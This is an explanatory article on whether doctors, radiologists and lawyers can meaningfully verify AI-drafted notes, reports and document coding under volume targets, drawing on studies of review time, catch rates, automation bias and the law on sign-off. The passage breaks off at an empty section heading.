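# Can professionals meaningfully check AI output under volume targets? Review time, error detection and the law

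## What does it mean to check an AI output, and what decides how much time there is for it?

Human review of AI output means that a qualified person examines what an AI system has produced before anyone acts on it. A radiologist edits and approves a report that software has drafted from a scan. A family doctor corrects a visit note that software has written from a recording of the consultation. Lawyers oversee programs that sort large collections of documents for a lawsuit, and insurers' doctors rule on treatment requests that an algorithm has already screened. The employer hopes to combine the machine's speed with the professional's judgement.

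How much judgement a professional can apply depends partly on review time, which is the time they spend on one item before approving it. A volume target is the number of items that an employer or payment scheme expects in a given period, and it becomes a quota when the employer enforces it. A doctor paid per report in effect has a target, even without a set number, because every extra minute spent on one report reduces their income.

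### Verification and sign-off

Checking an AI output can mean verification or sign-off. Verification means comparing the output with the evidence behind it (the image, the record, the document) before relying on it. Sign-off means a professional's formal approval of the output, whether or not anyone verified it. Verification may leave no record, so signed reports can look the same whether the signer compared all of them with their scans or none.

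If software drafts a chest X-ray report containing the words "no pneumothorax" (no air has leaked into the space around the lung), the radiologist verifies that line by following the edge of each lung on the image. Reading the draft for spelling and sense is a lesser check. The American College of Radiology, the US professional society for the field, describes the final report as the definitive record of an examination and asks for proofreading in its *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*. It also accepts an electronic or rubber-stamp signature if access to the device is secure and neither state law nor the facility forbids it. A radiologist could proofread and sign a report without looking at the lungs. In a passage about staff who are not physicians, the College defines an interpretation by its content and "the nature of intellectual activity which produced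 it". By that definition, the professional work is reading the image, not signing the report.

For visit notes, the software is an ambient scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the note or letter. Suppose a patient mentions a sister's blood clot and the draft lists the clot in the patient's own history. To verify the line, the doctor has to compare it with the recording, the transcript or a memory of the conversation. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, makes users accountable for accuracy in *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*. It tells them to check every note "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review", but doesn't specify how long that is. Playing back a fifteen-minute consultation at normal speed takes fifteen minutes, which could easily be more time than the tool saves, so doctors are likely to rely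 heavily on memory. NHS England also allows organisations to delete the recording and transcript once the professional has signed off the summary, unless they need them longer to monitor the tool. Once these are deleted, a later reader has little to compare the note with.

In litigation, different people perform the two acts. During discovery in US civil cases, each side must hand over documents that answer the other side's requests. To code a document is to mark it as relevant or not. In technology-assisted review (TAR), people code some of the documents, and software uses their decisions to classify or rank the rest. People typically do not review the documents that the software predicts to be irrelevant, according to EDRM/Duke Law's *Technology Assisted Review (TAR) Guidelines* (2019). Verifying one coding decision means opening the document and reading it against the request.

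Sign-off comes later and covers the whole response. *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, part of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, requires at least one attorney of record to sign, certifying a belief "formed after a reasonable inquiry". The rules' Advisory Committee explained in its 1983 note on *Rule 26* that the lawyer certifies a reasonable effort to see that the client has provided all the responsive material available, not that the client's factual answers are true. The court decides what is reasonable based on all the circumstances. A lawyer can therefore properly sign for a production drawn from a collection that no person has read in full, provided the selection method was sound.

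Health insurers practise utilization review, in which they decide whether the care a doctor has requested is medically necessary. For example, a program might mark a request for a knee scan as failing the insurer's criteria because it found no record of physiotherapy. Verification means opening the patient's file, looking for the physiotherapy, and asking whether the criterion fits this patient. Sign-off is the click that issues the denial in a doctor's name. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, to deny care on grounds of medical necessity. On the bill author's page, the California State Senate presents this as reinforcing human oversight. The clause specifies who must decide, but not which parts of the file that person must open or for how long.

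A professional's signature carries legal weight because of the standard of care, the level of skill and care below which the law treats conduct as negligent. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law often guide courts, adopted a new wording of the standard for US medicine. Under the new wording, doctors must show the skill that comparable providers would regard as competent in a comparable situation, epocrates' *Malpractice* (2025) reports. Many courts will still rely heavily on what doctors customarily do, according to the abstract in the American Law Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025). The signer usually carries the blame because they hold the licence, owe the duty and have adopted the output as professional work, whereas nobody can sue software or strike it off a register. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM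 Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* accordingly places responsibility and liability on practices and their physicians. Employers can be liable too. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that a claim may fall on the hospital trust or primary care provider, but describes the law on this point as largely uncharted. Some writers use the term "liability sink" for a signer who bears the blame but has little power to prevent the errors.

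### How to measure accuracy

To define the usual measures, suppose a reader checks 1,000 chest X-rays, 20 of which show a cancer. Prevalence is the share of items that contain what the reader is looking for, here 2%. Suppose the reader marks 65 X-rays as suspicious, and 16 of those show a cancer.

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reader found, 16 out of 20, or 80%. Lawyers call this recall when the targets are relevant documents. Specificity is the share of cancer-free films that the reader passed as clear. The reader wrongly marked 49 of the 980 cancer-free films, so specificity is 95%. Precision is the share of marked films that show a cancer, 16 out of 65, or about one in four.

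Precision rises with prevalence even when the reader's skill stays the same. If 200 of the 1,000 films showed a cancer, this reader would find 160 and raise 40 false alarms, and precision would rise to 80%. So a precision figure from a specialist clinic may be a poor guide to precision in a screening programme.

All of these measures need an answer key, which in professional work is often another professional's opinion. Relativity, a widely used document review platform, calculates recall and precision by treating human coding decisions as correct. Its manual, *Review validation statistics*, notes that validation does not check for human error.

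The catch rate is the share of an AI system's errors that the human reviewer detects and corrects. It resembles sensitivity in cancer screening, but for AI errors instead of cancers. It is easy to confuse with the accuracy of the finished work. If an AI system gets 96% of its drafts right, a reviewer who approves all of them unread will deliver work that is 96% accurate but have a catch rate of zero.

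The number of changes a reviewer makes doesn't measure how well they check AI output. The American College of Radiology suggests that practices may track how often users override or modify AI results, to find people who need training or models that perform badly. But few overrides could mean an accurate model or an inattentive reader, and somebody has to determine independently which outputs were wrong to tell the difference.

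### The time budget

The average time available for each item follows from simple arithmetic:

Seconds per item = (working seconds − interruptions and other duties) ÷ number of items

If telephone calls, meetings and breaks take up two hours of an eight-hour day, six hours remain. With a target of 50 items, each gets 432 seconds, a little over seven minutes. If the employer raises the target to 65, each gets 332 seconds, about five and a half minutes.

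These figures are upper limits on total review time, which has to cover writing, editing and filing as well as verification. If those first three tasks take 200 seconds per item regardless of the target, the professional has 232 seconds left to look at the evidence at 50 items a day, but only 132 at 65. Raising the target by 30% therefore cuts the time for looking at evidence by 43%.

If an AI draft cuts writing and editing from 200 seconds per item to 100, the professional can handle 65 items and still have 232 seconds to review the evidence for each, the same as before. A higher target therefore doesn't prove that professionals have less time to check each item. They have less if the employer raises the target by more than the time saved allows, or if correcting drafts takes longer than the employer assumed when setting the target.

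The employer or the payment scheme largely controls the number of items, and the employer has considerable influence over meetings and other duties. The reviewer decides how to divide the time between items, giving one minute to a clearly normal film and twenty to a complicated one, and can add time by staying late. An average of 332 seconds may therefore be plenty on a day of simple cases but too little on a day of hard ones.

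### How many errors get through

A second formula connects the workload to its results:

Expected uncaught errors per day = items × AI error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Here the AI error rate is the share of outputs that contain an error, and each faulty output counts as one error. The table uses invented numbers, with an error rate of 4% throughout. Its middle column separates the effect of the extra items from the effect of a lower catch rate.

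| | 50 items, 60% caught | 65 items, 60% caught | 65 items, 50% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors per day | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 1.2 | 1.56 | 1.3 |
| Uncaught errors per day | 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.3 |

Moving from the first column to the last adds half an uncaught error a day. About half of that increase comes from handling more items and the rest from the lower catch rate. Over 220 working days, the total rises from 176 uncaught errors to 286. A better AI system could cancel the increase, but at 65 items a day and a 50% catch rate, its error rate would have to fall from 4% to about 2.5%. The formula leaves out the harm a reviewer does by "correcting" a draft that was right.

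The catch rate is the contested one of the three quantities. A work log gives the number of items, and an audit of a sample can estimate the AI error rate. The catch rate depends on what a person does with the seconds available, and it may change when the number of items or the AI error rate changes.

Review time is the obvious influence on the catch rate. If reviewers catch the same share of errors in 332 seconds as in 432, the higher target in the example leads to 0.24 more missed errors a day, and an employer might reasonably accept that in return for having 15 more patients' scans read. If the shorter time cuts the catch rate by ten percentage points, the increase is 0.5 missed errors a day. An employer and a professional who disagree about a target may differ only on how much the shorter time lowers the catch rate.

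Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as an AI system becomes more accurate, because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. If the system's error rate halved from 4% to 2% on 50 items a day, but the catch rate fell from 60% to 40%, uncaught errors would fall from 0.8 to 0.6 a day. That is a reduction of a quarter, compared with half if the catch rate had stayed the same. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion against the available evidence, could also lower the catch rate, and NHS England lists it among the risks of ambient scribes.

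The kind of error also matters. NHS England warns both of gaps in the documentation and of drafts that turn a patient's hypothetical remark into a confirmed diagnosis. A doctor reading the note can question a wrong statement on the page, but to catch an omission has to notice that something is missing. If the two kinds of error were equally common, an overall catch rate of 60% could mean that reviewers caught 90% of wrong statements and only 30% of omissions. Two hospitals with the same overall rate could be running quite different risks, because the formula counts a misspelt street name and a missing drug allergy as one error each.

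## How much time does AI save professionals, and do employers turn it into higher targets?

Studies of AI scribes mostly find that they save about one or two minutes of documentation time per visit. AI-drafted replies to patients save less, and may take more time than they save when the time spent reading unused drafts is included. Doctors who adopt scribes see slightly more patients, even where nobody requires them to. The evidence that employers have raised their expectations because of AI comes from a survey of doctors.

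### Visit notes

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial of 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties. For two months from November 2024, a third had Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a third had a rival scribe, Nabla, and a third worked as usual. Compared with the usual-practice group, doctors with Nabla cut the time they spent on notes by 9.5% (plausible range 1.8% to 17.2%). Doctors with DAX cut it by 1.7%, which is too small to distinguish from no change. Both groups used their scribe in only about a third of visits. These figures measure the effect of having a scribe available, so the saving in visits where doctors used it may have been larger.

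The doctors also rated how often they found clinically significant inaccuracies in the drafts. The averages on a five-point scale were 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, which corresponds to "occasionally". The trial recorded one mild adverse event. The ratings show that the drafts need checking, but they cover only the errors that doctors noticed, so they can't be used to calculate the AI's error rate or the share of errors that doctors catch.

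A second randomized trial, in which groups of clinicians started using the scribe on different dates, found a larger saving of 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) of documentation a day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary use on a much larger scale, comparing 1,809 clinicians who received an AI scribe at five US academic health systems with 6,772 colleagues who did not. Relative to the change among those colleagues over the same period, adopters' documentation time fell by 16 minutes for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, or about 10% of the initial 2.68 hours. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes. Most adopters had opted in, so they may have differed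 from their colleagues in ways the comparison could not account for.

Total time in the electronic record fell by 13.4 minutes, slightly less than documentation time did, and work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have spent some of the saved time on other work, such as answering messages or checking documentation for accuracy, but they did not measure where the time went.

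Two smaller studies measured the time saved per patient. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* (Pearlman, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compared 125 volunteers who used a scribe with 478 non-users at the University of Chicago, weighting the groups to make them similar. The scribe users spent 1.8 fewer minutes in notes per appointment. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, 2026) used observers instead of computer logs to time nine clinicians over 169 consultations at a Singapore hospital. Average documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes. Total time per patient fell from 13.7 to 13.2 minutes, a change that could easily be chance. Clinicians also spent more of the consultation looking at the patient.

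*Beyond Time Saved* cites a meta-analysis that pooled 14 studies and found a moderate reduction in documentation workload, but the results varied considerably and the studies were generally of low quality. Users' own estimates of the time they save are unreliable. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a study of health professionals using generative AI for documentation, users thought they saved about 26 minutes a day, yet their documentation burden did not differ significantly from that of similar non-users.

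Doctors can also spend less time on a note because they check it less. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that, across 960 AI drafts, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 drafts unchanged. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. A doctor may make few edits because the draft is good or because they read it carelessly, and time logs don't show whether the time was saved by typing less or by not reading.

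AI scribes may also give doctors more to read. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, summarises a quality improvement study in which scribe users spent modestly less time documenting and produced longer notes. If that pattern is general, the attention doctors give each line of a note falls by more than their documentation time does.

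### Replies to patient messages

Some online patient portals now offer doctors an AI draft of their reply to a patient's message. Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, analysed the computer logs of 75 professionals at a large New York health system over about ten months. The professionals started from the draft only 19.4% of the time. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports a total of more than 55,000 messages and a median reply time of 331 seconds when professionals started from the draft, compared with 355 seconds when they wrote from scratch.

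A saving of 24 seconds on about a fifth of messages averages less than five seconds per message. Professionals would lose all of that saving if they spent six seconds glancing at each draft they rejected. The software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that nobody answered. According to TechTarget, the researchers estimated that reviewing a draft adds 135% to the time spent on a message, though they could not be certain whether people who ignored a draft had read it. The 24-second figure may also overstate the saving, because professionals probably chose drafts for the easier messages.

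Overton (2026), in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, describes a similar split in a later study. Adoption of the drafting tool was associated with longer turnaround times, but use of the drafts was associated with faster replies. Clinicians' after-hours work did not fall. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, most of them simulations. It found that clinicians in live pilots rarely used the drafts and almost always had to edit them. Many felt less burdened, even though measured time savings were inconsistent.

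Editing explains part of this. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) trained AI models on 144,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a US hospital and tested drafts on sets of 100 to 300 messages. Another model compared each draft with a clinician's reply and estimated how much the clinician would have to add and delete. In one test, small models without special training covered 26% of what the clinicians had written, and only 7% of the content in their drafts matched the clinicians' replies. Training the models on what clinicians typically include improved the overall score by about a third.

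That study did not measure how long clinicians took. Its method could also overstate the editing, because a doctor might be happy to send a draft that differs from what they would have written. The strongest models it tested date from 2025, and newer ones may need fewer corrections. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, the family doctor Tim Burdick, whose colleagues say that drafts save them about 25% of their time on shorter messages. Burdick guesses that the benefit would become substantial only if doctors had to edit less than 30% of a draft.

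Editing time depends on the subject of the message. Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, reports that Poursoltan and colleagues found that messages about clinical interpretation took the most extra time each, while scheduling corrections took the most in total because they were so frequent. A flat target for messages per hour would therefore put the most time pressure on editing clinical messages.

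### How saved time becomes more work

In the United States, many employers pay doctors partly by the relative value unit (RVU). Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, assigns each service a number of units based on the doctor's work, the practice's running costs and the cost of malpractice insurance. It multiplies the total by a dollar rate to set the fee. Employment contracts usually count only the units for the doctor's own work, and often pay a bonus above a yearly threshold. A doctor on such a contract who uses 15 saved minutes to see another patient earns more, so saved time can lead doctors to see more patients without being told to.

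*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) measured billed units at the University of California, San Francisco, before and after 698 doctors gained access to an AI scribe. Compared with 867 colleagues, adopters billed 1.81 more units and saw 0.80 more patients a week. The researchers valued the extra units at $3,044 a year per doctor, or about $32 a unit. The university had set no extra productivity requirement, so the increase reflects doctors' own choices.

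The five-system study by Rotenstein and colleagues, which includes San Francisco, found a smaller increase of 0.49 visits a week relative to clinicians without scribes. Average weekly visits fell in both groups, from 28.2 to 26.8 for adopters and from 26.3 to 24.5 for non-adopters. None of the five organisations required clinicians to book more patients in return for a scribe. Pearlman and colleagues found no change in monthly appointments, but with 125 users over three months they could easily have missed an increase of half a visit a week.

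Units can also rise without more patients. In San Francisco, adopters brought in 0.04 more units per visit, and Holmgren and colleagues want further research on whether doctors were billing more accurately or inflating the complexity of their visits. *Policy brief*, a paper on scribes and billing, argues that the business case for these tools increasingly rests on more intensive coding, meaning billing for visits at higher levels of complexity. It cites the scribe company Ambience Healthcare, which advertised in July 2025 that its platform "drives revenue-cycle performance". More intensive coding doesn't shorten the time per patient, but the doctor also has to verify that the visit justified the higher code.

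Employers can turn saved time into higher targets more directly by shortening appointments. Clinics book in blocks of perhaps 15, 20 or 30 minutes, so it is hard to shorten an appointment by just the one minute saved. Cutting a 20-minute slot to 15 would remove several times as much time as the scribe saved. Neither the Chicago study nor the Singapore one found significantly shorter appointments.

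Where a client pays a fixed fee per document or case, competition could push the fee down to match the faster pace, and the reviewer would then need to review more items to earn the same income. An employer could also keep the volume constant and cut staff, which would raise the number of items per person just as a higher target would. None of the scribe studies above tested either possibility, so the argument for both is based on incentives.

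Comparisons between colleagues could put pressure on doctors less openly than formal targets. Rotenstein et al. and Pearlman et al. both took their figures from Signal, a database run by the record-system company Epic that logs how long each clinician spends in notes, in the record as a whole and after hours. A manager with the same data could show doctors how they rank against their peers. Such a ranking would reward a doctor who signs drafts unread, because it would reflect the time saved but not the missed errors.

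### Who gets the saved time?

The main evidence of rising expectations is a survey by Doximity, a health technology company that has an interest in the subject because it offers a free AI scribe. *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains* (Hughes, 2026) reports that a fifth of the doctors who responded say they face higher expectations for productivity because of AI, and 42% worry that they will in future. More than 40% think that doctors should receive most of the savings if AI helps them work faster. The survey records doctors' perceptions, which might differ from employers' records, and does not measure how far targets rose or whether the increase exceeded the time saved.

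At the HLTH health technology conference in November 2026, doctors who develop health AI disagreed about whether the time it saves would benefit patients (Health Data Management, *Doctors disagree on whether AI’s time savings will reach patients*, 2026). Carolyn Jasik of Verily Health expected AI to bring doctors closer to their patients. Haider Warraich, a cardiologist who manages a programme at the federal research agency ARPA-H, asked what incentive a health system would have to spend the time on longer conversations. Jasik accepted his point about financial incentives and predicted a two-tier system in which some patients pay for extra time with a clinician.

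Both were forecasting. The studies of visits give each forecast some support. American doctors saw a few more patients where pay and schedules allowed it, while clinicians in Singapore made more eye contact instead of seeing patients faster. However, the American increases were small, and the Singapore clinicians knew that observers were timing them.

Employers have a reasonable case for claiming at least part of the time saved. Patients who cannot get an appointment may come to harm while they wait, and more careful checking of other patients' notes does not help them. If each of the 1,809 adopters in the five-system study saw half an extra patient a week, that would add about 900 visits a week. At the HLTH debate, Ami Bhatt, chief medical officer of the wearable-device company WHOOP, argued that continuous support between visits could free appointments for patients whose conditions are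 getting worse. Scribes also cost money, and Rotenstein and colleagues estimated the extra revenue at only $167 a month per adopter, which may or may not cover the licence and the cost of introducing it.

*Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, a paper on Cleveland Clinic's introduction of the tools, acknowledges that doctors wanted scribes largely as relief from paperwork. An employer that fills every saved minute with appointments may undo that relief. Scribes may also save less time than users' enthusiasm implies. Rebecca Mishuris, chief health information officer at Mass General Brigham and senior author of the five-system study, said in her organization's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that the time savings were unlikely to fully explain the fall in burnout that other studies had linked to scribes. If doctors feel better mainly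 because the work takes less effort, a manager who reads their satisfaction as spare capacity will set the target too high.

### What remains if the employer takes all of it

Suppose a doctor sees 16 patients in an eight-hour day, or 32 over two days, and spends 20 minutes with each. The documentation time that Rotenstein and colleagues measured before adoption, 2.68 hours, then comes to about ten minutes per patient, which fills the day. With a scribe it drops to about nine. Simulation studies cited in *For the record*, a review of the technology, found that clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. Assume therefore that editing and filing take five minutes, leaving four to compare the draft with what the patient said. (The split is a guess, since the 4.5 minutes probably included some checking.)

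If the target stays at 32 patients, the doctor can add the saved minute to checking, which makes five minutes in total. If the employer uses all the saved time for more patients, the target rises to 33 patients over two days.

| Minutes per patient | 32 patients, average saving | 33 patients, average saving | 33 patients, no saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total available | 30 | 29 | 29 |
| With the patient | 20 | 20 | 20 |
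| Editing and filing | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Left for checking | 5 | 4 | 3 |

A target of one extra patient every two days leaves the average doctor the same four minutes of checking on which the measured saving was based. If doctors reached that average saving partly by skimming their drafts, they will have to keep skimming to meet the new target. The doctor in the last column, whose scribe saves no time, loses a quarter of those four minutes. Many DAX users in the trial by Lukac and colleagues may also have saved no time.

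Doctors have much less time to check notes if their employer overestimates the time AI saves and sets targets accordingly. If the employer believed the 26 minutes a day that users claimed in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, it would ask for about 34 patients over two days, and a doctor with the average saving would have just over three minutes to check each note. If it cut appointments from 30 minutes to 25, that doctor could check the draft only by shortening the consultation or staying late.

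## How long do radiologists spend on a scan, and what changes when AI writes the first draft?

In most studies, radiologists take half a minute to three minutes to report a chest X-ray, and roughly 7 to 21 minutes to report a chest CT scan, which consists of many cross-sectional images. AI drafts usually shorten the reporting of X-rays, but the savings on CT are less consistent. None of the studies below found that AI drafts made reports worse, but most were too small, or counted errors too loosely, to detect a moderate rise in them. The evidence that hurrying causes radiologists to miss abnormalities comes mainly from those working without AI.

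### Looking, dictating and waiting

To report a scan, a radiologist looks at the images, compares them with earlier ones, dictates or types the findings, corrects the text and signs. Most studies measure "reporting time" from when the radiologist opens the scan to when the report is final, so it covers all these steps. Turnaround time also includes the scan's wait in the queue.

As with AI scribes, time measurements can't show whether a draft only saved dictation or also led the radiologist to look less, for instance by only glancing at the lungs after reading in the draft that they are clear. The difference matters because *Error and discrepancy in radiology* attributes 60–80% of radiology errors to perception, meaning that the radiologist did not notice an abnormality that was visible in retrospect.

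### Chest X-rays

The largest study of AI drafts in routine care, *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025), took place in a 12-hospital US health system. It compared 11,980 X-rays reported from an AI draft with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they began using drafts. About four in five were chest X-rays. Average documentation time fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, a saving of 29 seconds (plausible range 8 to 51). Radiologists who did not use the drafts got no faster over the same period, so a general speed-up is unlikely to explain the saving. But radiologists could choose whether to use each draft, and they may have done so more often for easy X-rays.

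They also changed a lot of the text, with a median of 31 word changes per 100 words of the draft in chest reports and 63 in other X-ray reports. Some of these changes were probably stylistic.

Experiments have found both larger and smaller savings. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* describes a study in which five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays with and without AI drafts. Reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds, and quality scores rose. The radiologists used AI only in the second session, according to *Enhancing Radiology Efficiency with Generative AI in Chest Radiography*, so familiarity with the films or the task could explain part of the saving.

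*From Bench to Bedside* (2025) avoids that problem because two junior radiologists independently reported each patient's X-ray, one with an AI draft and one without. Reports took an average of 119.4 seconds with a draft and 146.6 without. The published version, *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, also gives slightly higher quality scores for the reports written with a draft, 4.36 against 4.12. A senior radiologist then reviewed every report, a safeguard many practices would not have. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists cut their average writing time only from 114 to 105 seconds, a difference that could be chance, and one of them was slower with the drafts.

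*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, by Sridharan, Png and colleagues, describes a much larger time saving at a Singapore hospital. Eight experienced radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays without AI. After a four-week break, they reported the same films with software that suggested findings to accept or reject and built a report from the ones they accepted. Median reporting time fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. For films in the normal category, it fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds.

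The exact size of that saving is uncertain because the hospital's image archive timed the first session and the AI platform timed the second. The unaided medians are all whole minutes, which suggests that the archive recorded time less precisely. Average turnaround fell even more, from 876 minutes to 82, but nearly all of that was waiting time. The software had also reordered the queue, so turnaround is a poor measure of how long anyone spent looking at a film.

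The Singapore radiologists removed at least one suggested finding in 46.7% of cases and added one in 3.1%. Sridharan and colleagues read this as indirect evidence that the radiologists stayed vigilant. The removals show that they considered the software's suggestions. We can't tell whether 3.1% is a high or low rate of additions without knowing how many findings the software missed, and the researchers did not assess accuracy.

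Radiologists may also change how they treat drafts as they get used to them. In *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*, Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues studied five radiologists as they worked through 756 chest X-rays in seven successive batches, with AI drafts throughout. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* says that average reading time fell from 25.8 seconds at the start to 19.3 at the end, while the share of drafts accepted unchanged rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. The radiologists accepted 68.9% of the drafts for normal X-rays and 52.6% for abnormal ones.

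Practice with the software could explain both trends, but so could growing trust and less checking. Hong and her colleagues say that radiologists' greater willingness to approve drafts did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports, and they call for studies of whether radiologists become less strict about drafts the longer they use the software. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Hong has separately estimated that 15–20% of AI-generated reports contain unsupported statements, and she expects the problem to be solved soon. If 15–20% of the drafts in this study were faulty, readers who accepted 60% unchanged could have corrected every faulty draft or missed most of them.

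### CT scans

In *Impact of lung cancer screening on the workload of radiology professionals*, 28 of 36 survey respondents estimated that they spend 5 to 15 minutes on each screening scan report. A CT report covers many organs, so an AI draft can save more dictation but also gives the radiologist more text to check.

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) tested drafts that contained deliberately planted errors. Three readers each reported 20 chest CT scans, half from a draft and half from a standard template listing normal findings. The median time fell from 573 to 435 seconds with drafts. One reader's average rose from 947 to 1,015 seconds even though that reader's median fell slightly, so a few of the drafts must have added a lot of time.

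The researchers used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to write the drafts from the original radiologists' reports and to insert one to three errors in half of them. The other half were therefore probably more accurate than any drafts real software could have produced from the images. Finished reports contained an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors with drafts and 0.38 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper does not give the share of planted errors that readers caught. Four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a radiology AI company.

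*NV-Reason-CT* (2026) gives a larger saving, from 26 minutes per scan to 13, but the readers reported these times themselves. Self-reported times have proved unreliable in scribe studies.

Two much larger studies used hospital records to test software that finds and measures lung nodules (small spots that can be early cancers) but doesn't draft the whole report. At Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, researchers compared 39,323 chest CT scans from the year before and the year after the hospital introduced such a tool. AuntMinnie's *AI cuts chest CT reporting time* reports that median reporting time fell from 21.3 to 18.2 minutes. Chest specialists' reporting time fell 25%, while emergency scans took 7% longer. Other changes at the hospital between the two years could also have affected these times.

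Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography*, allowed for such changes by comparing chest CT scans with CT scans of other body parts, which the software did not cover. They analysed 185,044 reports by junior radiologists at two Beijing hospitals. At one hospital, drafting time fell by 1.4 minutes relative to the other scans, and the saving grew to 2.7 minutes by the second year. At the other, it rose by 0.9 minutes in the first year, which could be chance. Across both hospitals, relative drafting time rose by 0.86 minutes, but the hospitals had introduced the software at different times, and the researchers advise caution about the combined figure.

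Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, gives one reason such tools can slow people down. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), he says radiologists have to track down all the software's detections and decide which are false.

Liu and colleagues also left out the 3.2% of reports that took under half a minute, because they considered these times mostly computer artefacts. That is a reasonable way to clean the data, but it would also remove any report that a doctor submitted almost unread.

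### Where radiologists look

Eye tracking can separate looking at a scan from writing the report. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of eight readers at a German university hospital. Four were novices, including two medical students, and four were residents (doctors in specialist training) who had each reported thousands of chest X-rays. All eight reported the same 35 bedside chest X-rays in three ways: as typed free text, in a template with drop-down lists, and in the same template with AI suggestions already filled in.

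| Average seconds per X-ray | Free text | Template | Template filled in by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced residents, total time | 62.2 | 23.6 | 18.8 |
| Experienced residents, eyes fixed on the image | 8.1 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| Novices, total time | 114.0 | 51.0 | 31.1 |
| Novices, eyes fixed on the image | 28.4 | 16.5 | 8.8 |

The template alone accounted for 39 of the 43 seconds that the experienced residents saved. AI suggestions saved them another five seconds, which could be due to chance. Studies that compare an AI draft with a blank page may therefore overstate how much time AI saves, because an ordinary template would also save time.

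The experienced residents looked at the image for about as long with AI as without it, so nearly all the time they saved was on writing. The novices cut their looking time by more than two-thirds, yet their agreement with a panel of expert radiologists improved from 0.54 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Looking less did no overall harm because the AI's suggestions were mostly right. The study does not give separate results for the images the AI got wrong, so it does not show how well readers caught its errors.

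The AI's suggestions scored 0.81, higher than the reports of the readers who edited them, so on this measure the edits made the reports worse overall. The comparison may overstate the AI's advantage, since the researchers had trained it on X-rays from the same hospital. The researchers had also told readers that the AI was a work in progress, and six of the eight said they had little trust in it.

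With either template, readers tended to look less at the tops of the lungs and at structures outside the lungs and heart. Neither template had fields for these areas or for a pneumothorax, which can show at the top of the lung. The researchers scored only the findings on the template, so a missed pneumothorax would not have lowered the accuracy figures. Readers also used the three methods in the same order and could not zoom in, both of which could have affected their times.

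A second eye-tracking study found a similar split by experience. In *The Impact of AI on Eye Gaze Patterns in Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Belde, Kapaj and colleagues had six residents and six expert chest radiologists read 50 X-rays before, during and after using software that marked suspicious areas. The residents searched less systematically with the marks and did not return to their earlier pattern afterwards, while the experts' search did not change. This suggests that experienced radiologists' viewing habits are hard to disturb, though a less systematic search doesn't necessarily miss anything.

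The experienced residents in the German study fixed their eyes on each image for only six to eight seconds, even when they wrote the report themselves. The readers in Singapore could therefore have looked at the normal films they reported in 12 seconds. The comparison is loose, because the German readers only had to grade a short list of findings.

### What the quality checks could detect

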